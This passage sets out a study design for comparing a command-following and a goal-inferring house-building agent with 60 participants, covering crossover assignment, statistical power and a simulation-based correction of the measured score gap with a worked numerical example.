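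All 60 participants take part in this one comparison. Each builds a practice house alone, then one house with each agent. Half start with one agent and half with the other. The two houses are different and are chosen at random from the 400. If the agents' training involves chance, the developer trains each agent five times and divides the participants evenly among the resulting versions. Participants who give up keep the score they had reached, because dropping them from the results would hide a fault in the agent.

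At the end, participants build whatever they like with whichever agent they prefer. There is no blueprint to score these builds against, but the choice shows which agent people want when they set their own goal. If 40 of the 60 participants chose the same agent, that would be unlikely to happen by chance (p ≈ .01).

Suppose 60 people each use both agents, and the gap between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 20 points. The average gap then has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7.2 points. If each person used only one agent, with 30 people per agent, and individual scores also had a standard deviation of 20 points, the true gap would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detection.

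To make the correction, the developer computes each participant's simulated gap for the same two houses with the same two agents. This also adjusts for one house being harder than the other. The developer then applies the weighted formula to the gaps, estimating λ from half of the participants and using it on the other half. The halves are then swapped and the process is repeated.

Suppose people's average gap is +4 points, the simulated gap on their houses is +12, and the simulated gap on all 400 houses is +10. If the human and simulated gaps correlate at 0.3 and are equally spread out, λ is about 0.3. The corrected gap is 4 + 0.3 × (10 − 12), or 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to 8.2. This estimate from 60 people is as precise as an uncorrected estimate from 66 would be.

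The interval includes zero, so the study hasn't shown which agent is better with people. But the whole interval is below 10 points, so the developer can keep the command-following agent for now. Before relying on that, she should compare the agents using only each person's first round with an agent, although with 30 people per agent, this comparison can detect only a large difference. If the goal-inferring agent did much better in the first round but no better in the second, people may have learned to work around the command-following agent, and the better choice could depend on how long they will use it.
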